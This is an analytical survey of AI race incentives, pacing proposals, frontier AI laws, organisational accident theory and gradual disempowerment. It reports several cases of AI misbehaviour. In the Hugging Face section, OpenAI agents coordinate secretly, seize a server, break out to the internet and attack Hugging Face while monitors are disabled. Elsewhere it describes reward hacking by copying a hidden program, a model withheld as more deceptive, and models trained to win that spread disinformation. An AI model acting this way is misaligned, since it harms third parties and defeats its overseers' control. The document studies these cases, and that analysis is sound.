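*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also endangers whoever does it, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It disputes the view, which people who favour racing tend to hold, that each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. In the older model, this could mean that racers overestimate e. Two teams with e at 0.5 and µ at 1 would choose full safety in that model without any agreement.

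*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers in its model race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is, if it would strike all of them and the winner would gain a large advantage. Waiting doesn't protect a developer that expects its rival to race anyway.

Why competition weakens safety depends partly on who suffers from a failure. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hits every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which only the developer that skipped precautions bears the risk. This second assumption fits a faulty product that ruins one company better than it fits an AI that nobody can control.

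Another objection is that safety can help a company compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

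The race model can include such a reward. If full safety brought each of the two teams an extra 0.25 in customers and recruits, with proportionally less for lower safety, their safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, halving the risk. But customers and recruits reward the safety they can see, which may differ from what prevents a disaster.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can lead this race to the top only by also racing towards more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field.

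### What developers said in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They wanted society to be able to buy time if AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

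A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. They said the companies wanted a neutral party, backed by government, that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, economists' standard example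 of a collective-action problem.

Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing the option to slow down but warn that using it could delay new cures and other public benefits.

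Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's warning in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This is better evidence of what AI companies could realistically do than a public letter from their employees, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own for short periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. These cases are consistent with the race model, in which teams usually keep some precautions, but they are evidence against the simpler claim that competition always prevents a company from waiting.

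### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic decides in January that its security and safety work is not ready. Smaller research projects continue. The company wants to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

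Amodei gives his broader reasons in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a group against targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

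The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week November delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimated effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland adds that the forecasting model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how long each rule would delay two milestones if companies applied it to every improvement from now on.

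| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Postponing capabilities was also not the stated aim of the six-week delay, and better protection of the weights could be worth having even if the next model arrived only days later. But a developer could take a precaution that slows it so little even under competition, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant losing its lead.

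Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released two new models, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares, publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Investors may have been rewarding its reputation for safety, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

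Others replied that slowing down is not enough. Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

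### What binds the developers

A rule changes the race only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the speed a developer gains. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it sets no such penalty. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Under the accord, frontier developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

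The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals might not learn their findings and would still have to guess whether the company was keeping its word. Developers that did not sign, including every Chinese one, have made no such commitments.

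Three states have passed binding laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

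A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, so the fine alone would seldom outweigh the value of getting ahead. Most of these duties concern publishing and reporting, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI. Mowshowitz worries that a developer could satisfy such a law without changing how it operates. He claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and follows another. Smaller developers fall below the revenue threshold, and a state has little power over a foreign company that does no business in that state.

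A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would turn similar duties into federal law and permanently replace state rules. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, only one official in the Commerce Department could enforce it, so nobody else could act if that official chose not to. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability makes a developer bear more of the risk it creates, but no company could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

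### Slowing down together

If every developer slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind. On 3 September, the sponsors of the three state laws called on the companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders can verify, without waiting for governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Before the current debate, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposed a scheme in which developers would use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just occasional decisions to slow down.

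Amodei proposed making verification possible by having outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to this in September and that OpenAI soon followed. This is evidence for a race to the top. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

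Such evaluators could confirm how careful each company is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, but knowledge of how careful companies are would not necessarily do so. It could allow a company to promise to slow down on condition that its rivals do too, though a broken promise would still need a penalty. Amodei also warns that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

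The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules that auditors could check more easily than a general promise to be careful. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors could use for free. Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

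The group thinks the US government could impose such rules with little preparation. So far Trump has refused to slow AI development. At the signing of the accord, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. In the race model, that belief corresponds to an enmity close to 1, the level at which teams take the greatest risks. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

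Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as much as they can without letting China overtake them. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project still sees value in starting with American rules. Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal some of them, so slower American progress would also slow China.

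## How do incentives inside an organisation turn known hazards into accidents?

Competition puts pressure on a company, but people inside it decide which tests to skip and which warnings to act on. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that after many disasters, investigators find that someone knew about the danger beforehand. Researchers in safety science, who study accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, disagree about why organisations fail to act on what they know.

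The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, and each step triggers the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Two small faults can then combine into a disaster. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

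Research on "high-reliability organisations" is more hopeful. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and leave little time to react, yet they have few serious accidents. Their staff treat small irregularities as warnings, check each other's work and let a junior colleague stop an operation. Sceptics reply that a good record may partly be luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found many near misses, and concluded that Perrow's view fitted better.

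The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that reliability and safety are different. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software had worked as specified. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Someone has to define what the system must never do, have the power to prevent it, and receive accurate information about what the system is doing. This applies to managers and regulators as well as to software. Leveson is less fatalistic than Perrow because she thinks people can redesign a system of control that has failed.

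### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from one of the joints in its booster rockets, which were sealed with rubber O-rings.

The warnings went back to 1981, when engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas. The design allowed no erosion, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept a limited amount. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction before each flight.

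On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence. The engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The next morning it was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

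The engineers' evidence was stronger than it looked. Their charts focused on flights with damaged seals, some of which were in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. They had accepted slightly more damage each time until it no longer seemed like a warning, which she called the *normalisation of deviance*. Incentives still matter in her account, because tight budgets and schedules shaped what NASA came to see as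 normal. But new managers would probably have inherited the same standards, so the cause is more structural than the commission suggested.

Leveson's theory fits this case better than Perrow's, because engineers had foreseen the failure but the senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objections.

### What an audit of the model misses

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers repeat such mistakes when they treat safety as a property of a model. One of their examples is a model that selected American patients for extra medical care, using the cost of each patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have had the same fault.

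A test also protects no one if managers can ignore the result. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

Appointing an internal critic may achieve little for the same reason. According to Kroll and colleagues, an objection counts only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They give the example of the "error budget" that Google and other technology companies use for online services. If a service is allowed to be unavailable 0.1% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and engineers can delay new features once it has run out. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so has consequences. The method works partly because the company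 loses money when its service is down. When the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure may have to come from regulators.

Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence from disasters they selected. Many organisations rush their work and discourage people from reporting bad news without suffering a catastrophe, so these cases can't show how much each habit adds to the risk. Kroll and colleagues also accept that technical safety work is necessary.

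*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for tracing an agent's failure back to its causes. It borrows from aviation, where investigators work back from a pilot's error to supervision and then to the airline's practices. For an AI agent, investigators would start with mistakes in its reasoning, then look at its task, tools and information, and finally at its training and design. They would need the agent's activity logs, which companies often keep private. The method stops at the developer's design choices, and the logs would not show why managers made those choices or which warnings they had received.

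### Before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
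| 5–6 July | After a server fails, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They rebuild it and block the known flaws. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover its agents' role. |

In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had found it a week earlier. As at NASA, the warning had not reached the people who most needed it. The comparison is limited, because NASA had tolerated damaged seals for years, while OpenAI had about six weeks and repaired the flaws it had recognised.

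Several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were not running during the tests. The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking because they would have interfered with measuring the most its models could do. The models also lacked the products' standard instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI monitored some models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding. Monitoring the tests as well would not have lowered the models' scores.

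In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its products' standard instructions and software cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI ran these tests itself and already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call let the test continue.

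OpenAI has since changed that default. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe, which the managers of the Challenger engineers did not have to do.

The evidence that commercial pressure contributed is weaker. *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* (Newport) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company is reviewing its procedures separately. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish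 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so their review did not cover the decisions in May and June.

### Who has to be told?

OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, a day after finding evidence that its agents were involved. The United States has no general rule requiring such disclosure. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public. Narrower rules cover some consequences of incidents. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks.

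European law goes further. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. But future incidents may fall outside the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* questions whether the rules cover a model used only inside a company, like the one that carried out most of this attack.

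Companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment, according to Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Aviation deals with this partly by protecting people who report hazards. A law could protect employees in the same way and still hold their company responsible for any harm.

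### What departing staff said

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and said that the company's "culture is broken". Robinson had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft its policy for judging whether a model is too risky to release. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Robinson argued that releasing systems and then fixing their problems makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. Robinson thinks stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies, and wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. This is close to the high-reliability view. Perrow would have found the comparison less reassuring, because he saw nuclear power as a prime example of unavoidable accidents.

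OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Days earlier, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. That supports the company's claim that its tests can stop a release, though Robinson's criticism was about the wider culture. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around this time, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

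Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reports that Coxon warned AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Both saw a serious danger, but Hubinger stayed at Anthropic.

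### Training models to win customers

Commercial incentives can also shape the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the audience and chose between the texts. El and Zou then trained the competing models on the winning texts.

| Task | Gain from training | Side effects |
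|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These side effects appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low rate. The models were small, and the audience was simulated. Real customers can return a product or stop trusting a seller, which would make some lies less profitable.

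Something similar happened with a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, partly to make better use of user feedback, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The company withdrew the update within days, so a firm can correct this kind of fault when its users can see it.

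Rewards can also encourage misconduct when no customers are involved. While training the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rewarded an agent that had copied a hidden program instead of recreating it. The company found that this kind of cheating increased during training.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations don't establish that commercial incentives caused any of this harm, but courts and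 investigators can demand internal records that companies would not publish voluntarily. Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

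## Could people lose control of institutions even if every AI obeyed its operator?

Courts, voters and customers can force a company to change course. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of that kind of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if each AI system did what its operator asked, and that it could become permanent and end in human extinction. Nobody has observed the whole process. Researchers have documented a milder problem, in which people use AI to send public offices more requests than the staff can easily handle.

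### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things, and so can't neglect them too badly.

In the economy, people influence what companies make by spending money, which most of them earn by working. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60% of US economic output had gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending made up around 70% of output. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, most households would lose their income from work, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

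Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". The closest existing comparison is a *rentier state*, which lives off oil or similar revenue. It depends less on its taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

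Ideas have also depended on people, so a movement that ruined its followers usually shrank along with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and responded to ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could thrive without that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

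Competition encourages replacing people with AI in all three areas. A company that has a person approve every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a country may fear an enemy with a more automated army. Expectations add to the pressure, because employers will need AI sooner if students stop training for jobs they expect it to take.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human control in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. A government might be able to make up for a failure in the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People could then still buy what they need, but they would depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

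The argument combines claims of different kinds.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Historical | States that stay answerable to citizens whose taxes they don't need |
| AI can do nearly everything that institutions need people for | Forecast | Important work that AI can't do, or that customers want a person to do |
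| Competition rewards replacing people | Partly observable today | Companies and states that keep people in charge without falling behind |
| Institutions that don't need people will stop serving them | Inference | Laws, property rights and habits that last without that need |
| Losses in one area speed up losses in the others | Inference | Governments that correct the economy and stay accountable |

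The conclusion could be false even if the historical claim, the forecast and the claim about competition are all true, because needing people's work is only one reason why institutions serve them. Many countries support pensioners and severely disabled people who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working taxpayers fund that support and expect to need it themselves one day. There is no example yet of a society in which almost nobody's work is needed.

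### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch made an earlier version of the argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* continues when one participant is disrupted, and different participants can fill each of its roles. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

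Critch then tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates their managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade materials, construction and robot-built goods mainly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. Their products are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

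Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves while governments demand detailed reports. In the banking version, some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the rest follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. The retellings illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since Critch chose each ending.

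Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story seems to depend on misaligned AI. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would pay them the profits, and if food and air were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned AI chief executive would also explain the danger to the board and look for an agreement with other companies. He agreed that competition makes everyone produce and invest a great deal, but said it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds.

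Critch answered that the board would already have told its AI to act too quickly to consult anyone, because other boards had done the same. The boards would be caught in a collective-action problem. Critch also sees alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but Christiano expects aligned AI to help correct them.

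The two also disagreed about how much looking after people would reduce efficiency. Christiano thought the loss would be very small. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a large advantage early on. To see why the size of the loss matters, suppose two companies start out equally large. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends part of its returns on people and grows more slowly.

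| Yearly growth of the company that spends on people | Its size after 50 years, compared with the start | Its share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,100 times | 50% |
| 19% | 5,990 times | 40% |
| 15% | 1,080 times | 11% |

Even in the last row, the people the slower company supports could be vastly richer than today. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. This could become *absolute* disempowerment if the faster company outbid them for land and energy, whose supply can't grow a thousandfold. Property rights or a treaty might prevent that.

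Christiano's reply therefore holds only if AI tells operators unwelcome truths without being asked, operators still have the power to act on them, and rivals can enforce agreements with each other. Critch's account depends on operators continuing to hand over decisions despite such warnings, because waiting for an agreement would ruin them. The race between AI developers gives some support to each view, since company leaders have openly discussed the danger but have not agreed on a binding way to slow down together.

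### Would owners and voters keep control?

Losing a job is different from losing legal power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the disempowerment argument, points out that if AI systems own nothing, the income they generate goes to the people who own them, so wages could fall to zero without reducing the human share of income. Even if AI systems did earn money, people could tax it.

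Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, the essay predicts an extreme concentration of power among humans. The essay's rough guess is that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than everyone losing control of AI that works as intended. A few dozen people would lead the most important countries and AI companies. They would have truthful AI advisers and, like the two petrol stations, could keep cooperating because they deal with one another repeatedly.

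Duvenaud doubts that legal ownership is enough to keep people in control. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. But in both cases the power passed to other people with interests of their own, and AI that obeyed its owners would not be a rival in the same way. Duvenaud concedes that people might keep a small income from their property forever, but puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That estimate is a personal judgement that goes well beyond what these examples can support.

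It may matter little to most people whether a few owners hold all the power or nobody does. The case is much stronger for a narrower conclusion that both sides accept: ordinary citizens could lose their influence without a coup or any illegal act, because employers and governments no longer needed them.

The critical essay also describes how even the owners might lose control. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies would sell it. People who profited from handing decisions to AI would adopt beliefs that justified doing so, while those who wanted truthful AI became a shrinking minority. This scenario requires AI that isn't reliably truthful, though not AI that seeks power, so better alignment could still prevent it. The essay's author found it more convincing than expected.

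Another objection is that institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues assume. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Those citizens worked and paid taxes, so being needed had not given them much say over policy. If this is right, people have less influence to lose, but they also have weaker institutions to defend it. Scholars dispute how to interpret the finding, and Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree.

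Norway is a more hopeful case because it has stayed democratic despite large oil revenues. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs workers.

### Offices that rely on effort

AI can disrupt institutions long before it replaces anyone. Writing an appeal or a public comment takes time, so most people don't bother, which keeps the number manageable for the officials who read them. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that AI removes this limit. Using a model to draft one reasonable comment is harmless, but a million such comments can overwhelm an agency.

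People have overloaded institutions without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI lets one person send a similar number.

Ordinary claimants can have the same effect without meaning to. Suppose a claim has a one in ten chance of winning €400, so filing it is worth €40 on average. Nobody gains by filing if writing the claim takes €60 worth of effort, but everyone with such a claim gains if an agent cuts the cost to €5. As with the restaurant bookings, each agent does what its user asks, and everyone else waits longer.

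In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) considered 2,288 government services across 12 countries. They found 84 cases, in 11 of the countries, where demand had changed and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases. In 87% of the cases, AI wrote the text and people usually handled the rest. Half the cases involved both more requests and more complex ones.

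Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed most of the rise to AI-written claims. A few of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long. If a court was using 95% of its capacity before such a rise, it would have a backlog of more than five months' work after a year.

| Service | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information requests in Australia | A wave of AI-generated requests | The government considered bringing back fees |
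| Consultations on Japan's energy plan | More comments, and more complex ones | Officials blocked some internet addresses and dismissed comments in batches |
| Objections to property valuations in the Netherlands | More objections, and more complex ones | A reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests |
| Disability benefit in Brazil | Fake medical certificates made with AI | Officials improved their detection tools |
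| Electronic lawsuits in South Korea | AI-assisted filings by people with little legal knowledge | A new service checks whether case numbers are genuine |

These cases don't prove that AI caused the surges, since in some of them demand was already rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials may also miss cases, because a long AI-written letter is easier to recognise than an extra online form. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and expect that governments can stop most floods.

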